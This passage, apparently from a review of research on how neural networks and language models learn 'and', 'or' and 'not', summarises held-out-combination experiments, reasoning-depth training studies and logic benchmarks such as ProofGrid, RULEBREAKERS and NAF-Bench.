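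The LSTM did best on "not" before "xor", although nothing in its design reflects the tree structure of a formula, so explicit structure is not the only thing that helps. The graph network, which has that structure built in, had trouble with "and" before "xor", which the transformers managed. After training without formulas containing that combination, it scored 76% on them, and 57% on those that began with it. Langedijk and colleagues tuned the LSTM and the graph network less thoroughly than the transformers, so small differences between the designs may not mean much.

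### Does the model skip the word "not"?

Most of the wrong answers above would be right if "not" were missing. To check whether this holds generally, Langedijk and colleagues deleted the "not" from each held-out combination and gave the model both versions. A model that ignores "not" should give the same answer to both, or at least answers that both fit the version without "not".

Ordinary transformers skipped the word "not" more than any other design for all three negated operators, and the graph network and the LSTM skipped it least. Skipping "not" explained the errors better than another mistake the researchers considered, in which the model attaches "not" to the wrong part and reads "not (a or b)" as "(not a) or b".

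They conclude that a transformer has to learn a specialised "not" for each operator. The results fit this, but there may be a milder explanation. To find a satisfying assignment, a model must be able to make each operator come out either true or false. Making "a or b" false requires both letters to be false, and "not (a or b)" gives the most direct practice at this. Some practice remains without that combination, since one way to satisfy "(a or b) xor c" is to make c true and the other two false. But the model can usually satisfy such formulas by making "or" true, which is easier. Part of what it lacks may be experience with false disjunctions, rather than a general "not".

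Deduction from a rulebook usually works in the other direction, using known facts to determine whether a condition holds. If "tall or kind" is false, the solver only has to flip that value to evaluate "not (tall or kind)". A network trained to compute truth values might generalise "not" more easily than one trained to find assignments, but these experiments did not test that.

The transformers handled the combinations that matter most for rulebooks. In most of the rulebook problems described so far, "not" applies to a single statement, as in "if Anna is tall and not green", which corresponds to "not b" and to "and" with a negated part. The transformers had difficulty when "not" covered a group, as in "if it is not the case that Anna is tall or kind". These experiments are evidence against the idea that a transformer trained on logic automatically learns a "not" that works everywhere, but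 they are not strong evidence that transformers misread "not" in ordinary rules. They don't test negation as failure, because the formulas use only the truth-table meaning.

### A missing row of a truth table

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) reports a more positive result. The first of its two experiments withholds one row of an operator's truth table instead of a combination of operators.

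The network sees a row of 101 cells, each 0 or 1, and predicts how the row will change. A cell's next value is the xor of its current value and those of its two neighbours, which is 1 if exactly one or all three of them are 1. The truth table has eight rows, one for each pattern three cells can form. Gray picked one pattern and never scored the network's predictions where that pattern occurred, so the network never learned directly what it produces.

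Xor makes it impossible to guess the missing row from similar ones. Suppose the missing pattern is 110, whose correct output is 0. Changing any single cell gives 010, 100 or 111, and all three have the output 1. The patterns that differ in two cells (000, 011 and 101) have the output 0, and the one that differs in all three (001) has the output 1. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights a method gives to patterns at distance 1, 2 and 3, the total vote for the correct answer is

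−3w₁ + 3w₂ − w₃.

This cannot be positive if closer patterns count at least as much as more distant ones. Gray proves similar results for several standard methods that predict from similarity. The experiment therefore addresses a form of Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues' worry that a network may imitate a rule by relying on resemblances between its inputs.

The training data still contains indirect evidence about the missing row. The network predicts four successive steps, using its own predictions as input for the next one. If it gets a hidden cell wrong at the first step, it will get neighbouring cells wrong at the second, and the training loss counts those errors. Gray calculated that two steps are always enough to determine the hidden outputs, though one is not. "Never seen" in the title therefore means that the network was never given the hidden outputs directly, although they could be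 worked out from what it was given.

The network needed long training to recover the hidden row. After 50 passes through the data, it had failed on six of the eight patterns in all ten runs of each. After 220 passes, it recovered these six in 47 of 60 runs. Most of the remaining failures involved 000 and 111. The network generally made little progress on the hidden row until its accuracy on the visible ones exceeded about 85%.

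Gray also tested a five-cell rule with 32 rows that combines xor with two "or"s and an "and". With eight rows hidden, the network reached an average accuracy of 96.7% on them. A network trained to predict only one step scored 63.1%, about what it would get by always giving the most common output. All ten runs still succeeded with 14 hidden rows, but none did with 16, and average accuracy dropped to 55.3%.

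### Missing pairs of operators

Gray's second experiment is closer to the one on formulas because it withholds a combination of operators. It uses seven operators on whole numbers from 0 to 63, each written as six binary digits. "And", "or", "xor", "nor" (the negation of "or") and "nand" (the negation of "and") apply to each digit separately. The other two operators shift all the digits one place to the left or right.

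The network receives five numbers, such as 12, 10, 3, 13 and 5, and has to work out which two operators turn the first three into the fourth. Here they are "or" and "xor", since 12 or 10 is 14, and 14 xor 3 is 13. The network then applies the second operator to 14 and the last number, and writes out both calculations: 12 or 10 is 14, and 14 xor 5 is 11.

Seven operators give 49 ordered pairs. Gray trained a network on 48 of them and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every pair. The network was 88% to 94% accurate on the pairs it had seen. On the missing pair it averaged 41.8%, ranging from 9.2% to 73.2%. This is less than half its accuracy on familiar pairs, but well above the 4.3% average of the best similarity-based method.

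The table gives percent accuracy for four missing pairs. The third column is for a network trained to name the operators without writing the intermediate numbers. The last column is for a program that estimates each operator's truth table from the training examples and then tries every pair.

| Missing pair | Network that writes its steps | Network that only names the operators | Estimated truth tables |
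|---|---|---|---|
| Xor, then or | 73.2 | 29.1 | 100 |
| And, then left shift | 55.3 | 14.5 | 99.2 |
| Nand, then or | 54.4 | 33.3 | 99.8 |
| Right shift, then xor | 28.2 | 6.1 | 99.8 |

Gray attributes the differences between pairs to shortcuts. Some operators are lossy, meaning that different inputs can give the same output. A right shift, for example, drops the last binary digit, so 6 and 7 both become 3. A network can then learn an approximate version of the operator that works on the 48 pairs seen in training but fails on the held-out pair. Pairs of closely related operators, such as "or" and "and", were also among the hardest. The outputs of "or" and "and" differ only at digits where the two inputs differ, so many examples barely distinguish them.

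Lossiness cannot be the whole explanation, because "and" followed by a left shift loses information at both steps, yet the network did twice as well on that pair as on a right shift followed by "xor". Gray also suggests that the examples for the harder pairs did not constrain the network enough, but the last column of the table counts against this. The training examples contained nearly everything needed to solve the missing pairs, if the learner assumed that each operator meant the same thing in every pair. Gray built that assumption into the program, but the transformer had to learn it and only partly did.

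Scores also depended heavily on chance. Three runs on "nand, then or" that differed only in their random starting values scored 37.0%, 47.6% and 78.6%. A single failed run is therefore poor evidence that an architecture cannot generalise. The work on formulas used at least two runs for each model.

The two studies are compatible. Gray shows that a transformer can infer something about an operator that its training data didn't show directly. Langedijk and colleagues found that it often doesn't do so for "not", in a task where the training data gave no indirect evidence about the missing combination. Gray's network could also write down the result of the first operator before applying the second, so the second operator always had a plain number to work on. Without this step, accuracy on the four pairs fell by a relative 39% to 78%. Langedijk and colleagues' transformers wrote only the final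 assignment.

### What text without answers teaches about "and" and "or"

The networks in both studies learned from problems paired with their correct answers. Pretraining on plain text might teach a language model the operators before it sees any logic problems. Two other studies, from 2021, tested this idea with artificial text made of logical formulas.

Traylor, Feiman and Pavlick (2021), in *AND does not mean OR*, gave each operator five interchangeable symbols. They trained small transformers and LSTMs to predict the next symbol in 100,000 formulas, then looked at the vectors the models had learned for the operator symbols. If a model has learned that the five symbols for "and" share a meaning, their vectors should be closer to one another than to the vectors for "or".

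The researchers compared four kinds of text:

- any grammatical formula
- only formulas that can be true, which excludes "a and not a"
- the shortest formula that separates two given situations from two others
- formulas that can be true, each followed by truth values for its letters.

In nearly all cases the models distinguished "not" from the other two operators. They could do this without learning what "not" means, because it applies to one expression while the others join two. "And" and "or" can appear in exactly the same positions, and the models mostly failed to tell them apart. Only one small transformer distinguished them completely, and only when the text explicitly stated the truth values.

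Restricting the training text to formulas that can be true gives a model very little evidence about what the operators mean. The text may include "a or not a" but never "a and not a", but such contrasts are rare because there are 5,000 different letters. Of the formulas that the small transformer produced, 1.8% were grammatical but contradictory after it trained on this text, compared with 2.3% after it trained on unrestricted text.

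Traylor and colleagues examined only the models' initial vector for each symbol. The models could still have learned the difference between "and" and "or" and represented it in later layers. Real text also gives many more clues to the difference than random formulas do. People write "both A and B" and "either A or B", and then act on what they have said.

The same researchers directly tested whether such text is useful in *Transferring Representations of Logical Connectives* (2021). They trained models on 500,000 consistent formulas and then on 100,000 pairs of formulas, where the task was to decide whether the first formula entails the second. Every formula appeared equally often with both labels, so a model could not get the answer from one formula alone. The table gives the best accuracy in percent, and guessing scores 50%.

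| Model | With pretraining on formulas | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 70.5 | 64.0 |
| LSTM | 70.4 | 68.7 |
| Model that ignores word order | – | 51.5 |

Pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy by 6.6 points, but none of the models came close to solving the task. They also did badly on separate tests of basic laws, such as whether A entails "not not A". The model that ignores word order did best on those tests. Traylor and colleagues conclude that it is hard to say whether pretraining gave the model any logical ability. Pretraining may have helped in other ways, for example by teaching the model how formulas are put together.

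### From two million parameters to billions

The ordinary transformer of Langedijk and colleagues has about 1.8 million parameters. Gray's network for pairs of operators has 180,000, and the models in the study of "and" and "or" have between 192,000 and 545,000. The largest T5 tested on RobustLR has 11 billion, about 6,000 times as many as the transformer of Langedijk and colleagues.

These experiments are hard to repeat on large language models because each held-back combination requires training a new model. Langedijk and colleagues suggest comparing the internal workings of a large model with those of several small ones, then using the closest match to predict how the large model generalises. They leave this for future work, so it is not known whether any of their four designs resembles a large language model closely enough to make such predictions.

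The most important difference between large language models and the models in these experiments may be training data rather than size. A large model's training data includes many sentences with "neither A nor B", program code with negated groups, and textbook statements of De Morgan's laws. If the model had learned a separate "not" for each operator, it could still answer correctly on all the familiar combinations, so ordinary tests would not distinguish it from a model that had learned one general "not". The experiments with missing combinations are evidence about how transformers generalise from limited data, but they don't imply that a large model will fail on "not (a or b)".

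Langedijk and colleagues link their result to reports that models from the Llama 3 and GPT-4 families struggle with negation in ordinary language. The link is loose, because those models have seen negated groups and so must fail for some reason other than a lack of examples. RobustLR's finding that negation is the hardest operator is also weak support, since it depended heavily on how many problems had the label Unknown.

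Longer training might also change the result, as it did for Gray's missing row, and so might other training methods, such as reinforcement learning. Researchers could test a large model without retraining it from scratch by teaching it an invented word for "not", using only single statements, and then putting the word in front of groups joined by "and" or "or". The model would already be able to handle the groups, but its training could not have included the invented word in front of one.

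## Tests of large language models that can write out their reasoning

Researchers can't easily keep a combination of operators out of a large language model's training data, but they can give the model new problems and let it write out its reasoning before it answers.

When a model writes out its steps, its number of layers no longer limits how long a chain of deductions it can follow. Each step can be short, and a person or a program can check the steps to find where a proof goes wrong. But longer solutions are more likely to contain a mistake. If a model gets 99% of its steps right and its errors are independent, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time.

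### Problems built backwards from the conclusion

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much training a model needs as proofs become deeper and the logic richer. Each problem, produced by a generator called ScaleLogic, contains facts, rules and four candidate conclusions, exactly one of which follows.

The generator works backwards from a conclusion, such as "Anna is quiet", and adds a rule that leads to it, such as "if Anna is tall and kind, she is quiet". It then looks for ways to support "tall" and "kind", and continues until the proof has the chosen depth. Any statement that still lacks support becomes a fact. Each new condition uses an adjective that appears nowhere else in the proofs, so every conclusion has only one proof. The adjectives are random five-letter strings, which keeps real-world knowledge out of the problem.

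The three wrong conclusions start out with complete proofs of the same kind. The generator then deletes one random fact or rule from each proof. In logics with "not", it may instead reverse one statement, turning "Anna is tall" into "Anna is not tall". Since each conclusion had only one proof, it no longer follows. Right and wrong conclusions therefore come with proofs of similar size, so a model gains little from counting rules, which BERT apparently did on SimpleLogic. Wang and colleagues checked 1,000 problems from each configuration with a theorem prover, which confirmed all the labels.

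This design tests "and" well. Suppose "quiet" needs both "tall" and "kind", and the generator has deleted the fact that Anna is kind. A model that treats "and" as "or" will still accept that Anna is quiet, and will often accept several of the four conclusions. The design is weaker at testing alternative proofs. No conclusion has a second proof, so a model can reject a conclusion whenever a piece of its proof is missing, without checking whether another rule supports it.

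There are five logics, each of which keeps the operators of the previous ones:

| Logic | Example of what it adds | γ | Increase in training when depth doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then only | If Anna is tall, she is quiet | 1.05 | 2.1 times |
| With "and" | If Anna is tall and kind, she is quiet | 1.67 | 3.2 times |
| With "not" | If Anna is tall, she is not loud | 1.77 | 3.4 times |
| With "or" | If Anna is tall, she is calm or loud | 2.11 | 4.3 times |
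| With "for all" | Anyone who is tall is quiet | 2.60 | 6.1 times |

"Or" appears in the conclusion of a rule, where forward chaining can't handle it. The generator either adds a statement that excludes the unwanted alternative, such as "Anna is not loud", or makes both alternatives lead to the same result, which requires proof by cases. "Not" has its open-world meaning, and no problem requires proof by contradiction.

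### How much training each operator costs

In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The model tried each problem eight times, and training made the attempts that ended in the right answer more likely. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the model could write any reasoning steps.

For each logic and each maximum depth D, the researchers counted the training steps T that the model needed to answer 90% of new problems correctly. The results fit the formula

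T = a × D^γ,

where a is a constant. If γ is 1, doubling the depth doubles the training. If γ is 2, it quadruples it. The table above gives γ for each logic. This formula fit better than exponential growth in all five, although the researchers tested only a limited range of depths and ran most settings once.

The ranking also held for other models. For Qwen3-8B, γ rose from 0.99 for the simplest logic to 2.53 for the richest. For Ministral3-3B, from a different developer, γ was 0.87 with if-then rules only, 1.37 with "and" and 1.39 with "not".

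"Not" appears to add very little to γ, which is only 0.10 higher than for "and". The two estimates have standard errors of 0.04 and 0.05. When Wang and colleagues measured training in computing operations rather than steps, both logics had a γ of 2.26. But the effect of "not" depends on which other operators are present. In a further experiment, they added "or" without "not" and compared all four combinations at depths from 6 to 14.

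| Operators | Training steps at depth 14 | γ |
|---|---|---|
| "And" | 32 | 1.47 |
| "And", "not" | 42 | 1.60 |
| "And", "or" | 56 | 1.95 |
| "And", "or", "not" | 145 | 2.28 |

At depth 14, "not" adds 10 training steps in a logic without "or" and 89 in a logic with it. This is probably because, without "or", a model can treat "not loud" as another adjective and ignore its relation to "loud". When a rule states that Anna is calm or loud, the model has to use "not loud" to exclude "loud".

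The logic in the third row has no "not", so it can't exclude an alternative, and proof by cases is the only way to reason from an "or" statement in these problems. The model still reached 90% accuracy at depth 14 after 56 training steps. This is better evidence about disjunction than high scores on "or" in conditions, which doesn't require supposing anything.

### The operator or the larger proof?

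Problem length doesn't fully explain γ. A rule with "and" has more conditions to prove, which makes problems longer. Wang and colleagues capped the number of rules, which kept proofs from growing exponentially, but problems with "and" were still longer than if-then problems of the same depth. At depth 24, problems with "and" averaged 1,528 tokens (words or parts of words) and took 95 training steps. If-then problems of depth 48 were slightly longer, at 1,687 tokens, but took only 40 steps.

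The mere presence of the words "and" and "or" doesn't explain the difference either. In another control, the researchers added them to if-then rules without changing the rules' meaning, as in "If Anna is tall and True, then Anna is quiet or False". For these rules, γ was 0.98, compared with 1.06 for the plain versions at the same depths.

These controls do not separate the operator from the shape of the proof. With "and", a proof branches. The model has to finish one branch, keep track of the result and go back to the other, and a solver with a perfect grasp of "and" would have to do the same. Proof by cases adds suppositions to keep track of, and "for all" lets one rule apply to two people. (Having a second person in the problem made no difference on its own.)

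The training method also affects γ. In the logic with "and", γ was 1.33 when training moved gradually from shallow to deeper problems, 1.70 when depths were mixed evenly, and 2.36 when every problem had the maximum depth. This range is wider than the gap between "and" and "for all" in the main experiment. So γ measures how quickly the training needed rises with proof depth under a particular training method, rather than how well a model understands an operator, and a higher value for "or" doesn't mean that the model misreads "or" more often.

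### The steps that the trained model writes

The reward did not depend on the reasoning steps, so the model could have learned to reach right answers through bad reasoning. Wang and colleagues checked this for a model trained in the richest logic up to depth 8. Training had raised its accuracy from 34% to 90% and the average length of its solutions from about 1,700 to about 5,600 tokens. They extracted every plain claim, such as "Anna is tall", from 1,768 solutions with correct answers and used a theorem prover to test whether each claim followed from the problem.

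Solutions contained 50.5 claims on average, and 94.6% of all claims followed. In 89.4% of solutions, the final answer followed from claims the model had already made. That leaves nearly three errors per solution, though some may be suppositions from a proof by cases that the program mistook for claims. The audit excluded solutions with wrong answers, which presumably contain more errors. Still, the model mostly followed the rules, and a shortcut that skips the deduction would be unlikely to produce so many correct intermediate results.

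The training also raised accuracy on logic puzzles from other sources, from 84.6% to 93.4% on one set of deduction puzzles and from 64.7% to 75.1% on another, ZebraLogic. When the same model was instead trained to copy correct proofs, its accuracy on ZebraLogic fell to 4.1%, although it scored 97.3% on ScaleLogic. Near-perfect accuracy on the training format again did not reliably predict accuracy on other puzzles.

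Even the best-trained models, those trained up to depths 12 and 14, fell to roughly chance level at three times their training depth. Wang and colleagues also tested six large models without any ScaleLogic training, using 30 problems at each depth. GPT-4o scored close to chance at depth 8 and DeepSeek-V3.1 at depth 20. Models trained to reason at length, including GPT-5.4-mini, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, did better, but their accuracy fell markedly beyond depth 12. Qwen3.5 was the strongest and stayed above chance even at depth 32. At depth 28, it was the only one of the six to match the trained 4-billion-parameter model, which scored 40%. Training on this one task let a model about a hundredth of Qwen3.5's size match it at that depth, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in organising a long search.

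### Proofs in a small formal language

A complete formal proof is much less likely than a multiple-choice answer to be right by luck, and almost never is. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 models on ProofGrid, a benchmark of 15 tasks. Models have to write proofs that a program can check, judge whether given proofs are correct, restore hidden parts of a proof and fill gaps in one. Most tasks use a proof language simple enough to explain in a short prompt and formulas made of letters and operators.

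The basic writing task has 400 problems, three quarters of which contain no more than three different letters. Three letters allow only eight combinations of truth values, so the logic is simple even when the formulas look complicated. One problem gives the following information, among other things:

- E and B are true.
- Either "if A, then not (E or not C)" is true, or "not B, and C or E" is true.

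Part of the task is to prove "not A", which can be done by supposing that A is true and considering the two alternatives in turn. Under the first, A leads to "not (E or not C)", which contradicts E. The second contains "not B", which contradicts B. Both alternatives are impossible, so A must be false.

Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly explained this argument in English, along with a second proof by cases that the problem required. It then failed to write a valid formal proof because it got the notation wrong. In the formal language, "p and q and r" means "p and (q and r)", but Gemini treated it as "(p and q) and r" and extracted the wrong part.

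Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore built a second, tolerant checker that repairs small errors. It fixes missing brackets, ignores the difference between p and "not not p", and accepts a step that takes the left half of an "and" where the right half was needed. It still rejects a conclusion that does not follow, or a step that treats an "or" as an "and". The table lists how many repairs it made in the 400 proofs by some of the models.

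| Model | Syntax errors repaired | Semantic or structural errors repaired | Repairs per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,027 | 171 | 3.0 |
| o4-mini | 649 | 363 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 176 | 291 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 | 72 | 274 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71 | 8 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 52 | 12 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12 | 29 | 0.1 |

With these repairs, the best models solve almost all of the basic problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro solves 94%, while DeepSeek-V3.1 solves 49% and GPT-4.1 solves 35%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that repairs help strong models most, because weaker models' proofs usually also contain deeper errors. In a harder division, built from problems known to need a lot of computation, o3 wrote correct proofs for 22% and o4-mini for 6%. No model solved the most difficult tasks in the benchmark.

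Success on the basic problems is good evidence that the best models can use "and", "or" and "not" according to their definitions, including in proof by cases, because a proof has to establish every intermediate result and the letters have no associations that could suggest the answer. The low scores on harder problems are less informative about the operators, since long proofs are hard to find even for someone who applies every rule correctly.

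However, models often wrote a faulty step in a proof but rejected the same inference when they saw it on its own. They could evidently recognise the error but didn't do so reliably during a longer task. If learning an operator means giving the right answer in every context, such a model has learned it only in part.

A much longer proof appeared in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A system built around a language model can therefore produce correct deductions far longer than any rulebook problem. This is weaker evidence about the model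 on its own, because Lean rejects invalid steps and the model can try again. Even a model that often misused "or" could finish a proof if it eventually found a valid step each time, and the finished proof wouldn't show the failed attempts. The number of lines is also a poor measure of the model's own reasoning because, as Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out, a single Lean command can carry out thousands of elementary steps.

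### Answers joined by "and", "or" and "neither/nor"

Models do much worse on some questions that need only one logical step. *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (Junias and Pacheco, 2026) pairs up possible answers to everyday questions. One question asks where you buy a glass of wine. The right option is "neither public park nor home kitchen", because both are unlikely places. Llama 3.1 8B chose "neither licensed restaurant nor home kitchen", which rules out the obvious place to buy wine.

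Each question has four options. In three versions of the test, all four options use the same operator, and in a mixed version the operators can differ. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four answer letters, on questions that people had checked. Guessing would score about 25.

| Operator | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned |
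|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And" | 71.9 | 80.9 | 84.1 | 82.5 | 93.6 |
| "Or" | 62.2 | 70.9 | 76.7 | 70.1 | 94.4 |
| "Neither/nor" | 13.1 | 13.4 | 23.5 | 39.6 | 89.5 |
| Mixed | 41.8 | 53.0 | 60.9 | 61.8 | 91.5 |

Both Llama models scored well below chance, which is about 25, on "neither/nor", so they must have chosen wrong options more often than guessing would. Junias and Pacheco found that Llama 3.1 8B tended to choose the pair containing the most plausible answers, as if "neither" and "nor" were not there. The small transformers of Langedijk and colleagues made a similar mistake when they ignored "not" in front of a group, although Llama must have seen "neither/nor" many times.

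Some of the difficulty comes from the questions themselves. For example, "Neither a public park nor a home kitchen" is an odd reply to someone who wants to buy wine. People got 70% right on "neither/nor" and 90% on "and", but they answered only ten questions of each type. GPT-4o-mini had also generated the individual answers, and people who checked them found that only 73.6% of the "neither/nor" labels were accurate. The high scores after fine-tuning may therefore partly reflect patterns in how the researchers produced the options.

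The models in the table had to reply with a single letter, so their scores don't measure what they could do if they wrote out their reasoning. Junias and Pacheco tested written reasoning only with Llama 3.1 8B, whose score on "neither/nor" fell from 13.1 to 8.2. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* repeated the comparison and added a second test, LOGICAL-SATA, in which the answers depend on a text passage rather than common sense. Written reasoning again made little difference for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.3 70B did best on "neither/nor" in LOGICAL-SATA when it wrote out its reasoning, but still scored only 28.9.

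Separating the logic from the content helped far more. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each simple answer, shown on its own, fitted the question. A program then applied the truth tables and selected the best option, using the fact that exactly one was right.

| Operator | Everyday questions: best direct score | Everyday questions: parts judged separately | Text passages: best direct score | Text passages: parts judged separately |
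|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Or" | 62.3 | 84.0 | 65.2 | 82.2 |
| "Neither/nor" | 13.9 | 76.8 | 15.2 | 73.4 |
| Mixed | 46.3 | 75.2 | 39.2 | 72.1 |

Scores on "and" changed much less. The model therefore had enough information about restaurants and kitchens to answer most of the questions, but failed when it had to combine two rejections. Another experiment by Junias and Pacheco supports this. They told Llama 3.1 8B which simple answers were plausible and asked it only whether a pair satisfied the operator. It was right in 69.2% of cases for "and", 58.8% for "neither/nor" and 51.6% for "or".

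This is fairly direct evidence that a small language model can fail to apply an operator even when it has the truth values of the parts. It doesn't support the same conclusion about the models that do well on ProofGrid, because Gemini 3 Flash Preview did much better on "neither/nor" than Llama did, without writing out any reasoning, and the tests include none of the strongest models that reason at length.

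### When a valid conclusion is absurd

All these tests count an answer as right if it agrees with the definitions of the operators. *RULEBREAKERS* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2025) covers cases where people don't reason by those definitions. Suppose that Anne is either in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden, and that she is not in Sweden. By the truth table for "or", if one alternative is false, the other must be true, so Anne is in Stockholm. Anyone who knows that Stockholm is in Sweden will reject that conclusion.

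Chan and colleagues generated 12,800 such problems and paired each with a normal one by changing the country or category. Half of the logical forms use "or", and the others use "if" and "not", as in "If Anne is in Sweden, she is not in Stockholm; she is in Stockholm; therefore she is not in Sweden." Replacing "Sweden" with "Germany" makes this inference sensible. A model gets credit for a pair only if it accepts the normal conclusion and rejects the absurd one, so random answers would succeed on 25% of pairs.

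Seven models from 2024 answered with one word and no written reasoning. Llama 3 8B did best, getting 61% of pairs right, while the much larger Llama 3 70B got 50%. Gemma 2 27B got 7%, and GPT-4o scored lower than Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters that got 21%. Gemma and GPT-4o accepted every normal conclusion, so nearly all their failures came from also accepting absurd ones.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the task. The fact that Stockholm is in Sweden makes the two premises contradict each other, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. "Anne is in Stockholm" is therefore a valid conclusion with or without that fact. People who reject it do so because they notice that something must be wrong with the premises, not because they misunderstand "or". In one of the human reasoning studies that Chan and colleagues build on, the 80 participants generally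 avoided such conclusions.

GPT-4o's answers would be right in a rulebook task, where the model is supposed to ignore what it knows about the world, but useless in a conversation about a real trip. They suggest that it has learned to apply "or" consistently, whatever the alternatives are. Formal validity is the right standard for testing whether a model has learned an operator's definition, but it isn't the only standard for good reasoning in English. A model that departs from it may be using knowledge that the experimenter wanted it to ignore.

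The instructions can make clear which standard applies, but this had a limited effect here. Chan and colleagues rewrote the question to ask whether the conclusion was correct given the context and common sense, and introduced the second premise as a matter of fact. Gemma's score rose 24 points to 31%, and Llama 3 8B's reached 69%.

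## Tests of which meaning of "not" a model follows

An answer that a researcher marks wrong may be right under another legitimate reading of "not". *PrologMCP* (Mensfelt, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from PARARULE-Plus, a large collection of rulebook problems. Two of the rules are "if someone is not dull then they are kind" and "if someone is kind then they are smart". No fact states that Charlie is dull, but other rules lead to that conclusion. Under ordinary negation as failure, "not dull" is therefore false and "Charlie is smart" cannot be proved. But PARARULE-Plus uses an unusual convention in which "not" in a condition refers only to the initial facts, so Charlie counts as not dull and the label for "Charlie is smart" is True. OpenAI's o4-mini answered False, which is correct under ordinary negation as failure, although the prompt had explained the PARARULE-Plus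 convention.

One test used 200 problems on which the usual reading of "not" gives a different answer or never finishes. o4-mini scored 94% on these, compared with 99.8% on a general sample, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95%, compared with 100%. When a model only translated the problem into Prolog and a program did the deduction, accuracy was 99% with GPT-4.1 and 100% with Claude. The translating models had some help, because their prompt explained how to write the unusual "not" in Prolog.

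### Switching readings on request

*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests whether models change their answers when only the reading changes. In one scenario, a service may be deployed if it has passed its tests and has approval. It has passed its tests, but nothing is stated about approval. The statement "the service may be deployed" is therefore Unknown under the open-world reading and False under the closed-world reading. A third, local reading treats unproved statements as false only for listed properties, so the answer depends on whether "may be deployed" is listed.

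There are 320 scenarios, each with all three readings. In 192 of them the reading affects the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | All problems | All three readings right, where the reading matters | Local reading, where the right answer is False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2 | 18.2 | 4.5 |
| Mistral Small | 80.4 | 27.6 | 31.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3 | 68.8 | 49.7 |
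| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6 | 77.4 | 62.2 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6 | 78.5 | 57.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.7 |

A strategy that ignores the stated reading can score 70% on all problems and 0% in the middle column, so the overall scores overstate how well models follow that reading. Models typically erred by answering Unknown when the instructions were to count a missing statement as false. RoBERTa and T5 made the opposite mistake on RobustLR. The instructions were probably clear, since Llama 4 Maverick's scores were near-perfect. But the rules in ClosureBench never contain "not" in a condition, so the benchmark tests the assumption behind negation as failure rather than the operator itself.

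### Four readings of a loop

The choice of reading matters more when rules form a loop through "not". Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, built a benchmark called NAF-Bench around such loops, and their example has four rules:

- a if b
- b if not c
- c if not d
- d if not b.

The query is a, and four established readings of "not" give four different results.

The first is procedural negation as failure (SLDNF), the method Prolog uses. To prove a, the program has to prove b, which requires showing that c fails. So it tries to prove c, which depends on d failing, which in turn depends on b failing. This brings the program back to b, so the search never ends.

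The well-founded semantics gives every statement one of three values: true, false or undefined. One way to compute them starts by assuming that every "not" condition holds. The rules then yield a, b, c and d, which are all the statements that could be true. In the second step, "not" holds only for statements outside that set. No "not" condition in the example now holds, so nothing can be derived and no statement is certainly true. Repeating the two steps changes nothing. All four statements are possible but not certain, so a is undefined.

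These two readings also differ on loops without "not". *On systematic construction of correct logic programs* (2025) distinguishes negation as finite failure from negation as possibly infinite failure. If the only rule is "p if p", Prolog searches for p forever, while the well-founded semantics makes p false.

The other two readings use stable models, which *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* (Gelfond and Lifschitz, 1988) defines by testing a guess at which statements are true. The test deletes every rule with a condition "not x" where x is in the guessed set, and deletes the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules. It then applies forward chaining to the rules that are left. If this produces exactly the guessed set, the set is a stable model. Gelfond and Lifschitz use a phrase from earlier work to describe such sets as "possible sets of beliefs that a rational agent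 might hold".

In the example, if b is in the set, c must be out, because b's only rule requires "not c". Keeping c out requires d to be in, but d's only rule requires b to be out. If b is out, d is in, which keeps c out and therefore puts b in. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so there is no stable model.

Credulous reasoning accepts a statement that is true in at least one stable model, so its answer to the query is No. Skeptical reasoning accepts a statement that is true in every stable model. Its answer is Yes, because no stable model lacks a.

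A loop with an even number of "not"s can instead produce more than one stable model. The rules "if Anna is not green, she is blue" and "if Anna is not blue, she is green" have two, one in which Anna is blue and one in which she is green. "Anna is blue" therefore follows under credulous reasoning but not under skeptical reasoning. Gelfond and Lifschitz thought there was hardly any reasonable way to choose between two such symmetrical models, and their original proposal applied only to rulebooks with exactly one stable model.

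### How NAF-Bench separates the readings

The main test has 120 rulebooks, 30 of each of four kinds. Bao and colleagues used existing solvers to compute the right answer for each rulebook under every reading. They then gave each model the rulebook five times in separate conversations, once with each reading named and once with none, which makes 600 prompts. The rulebooks use plain sentences, such as "proposition x is true if proposition y is not true", and the possible answers are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined". "Cannot be determined" is the right answer both for an undefined query and for a search that never ends.

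| Kind of rulebook | Credulous | Skeptical | Well-founded and procedural |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Even loop, query follows from one side | Yes | No | Cannot be determined |
| Even loop, query follows from either side | Yes | Yes | Cannot be determined |
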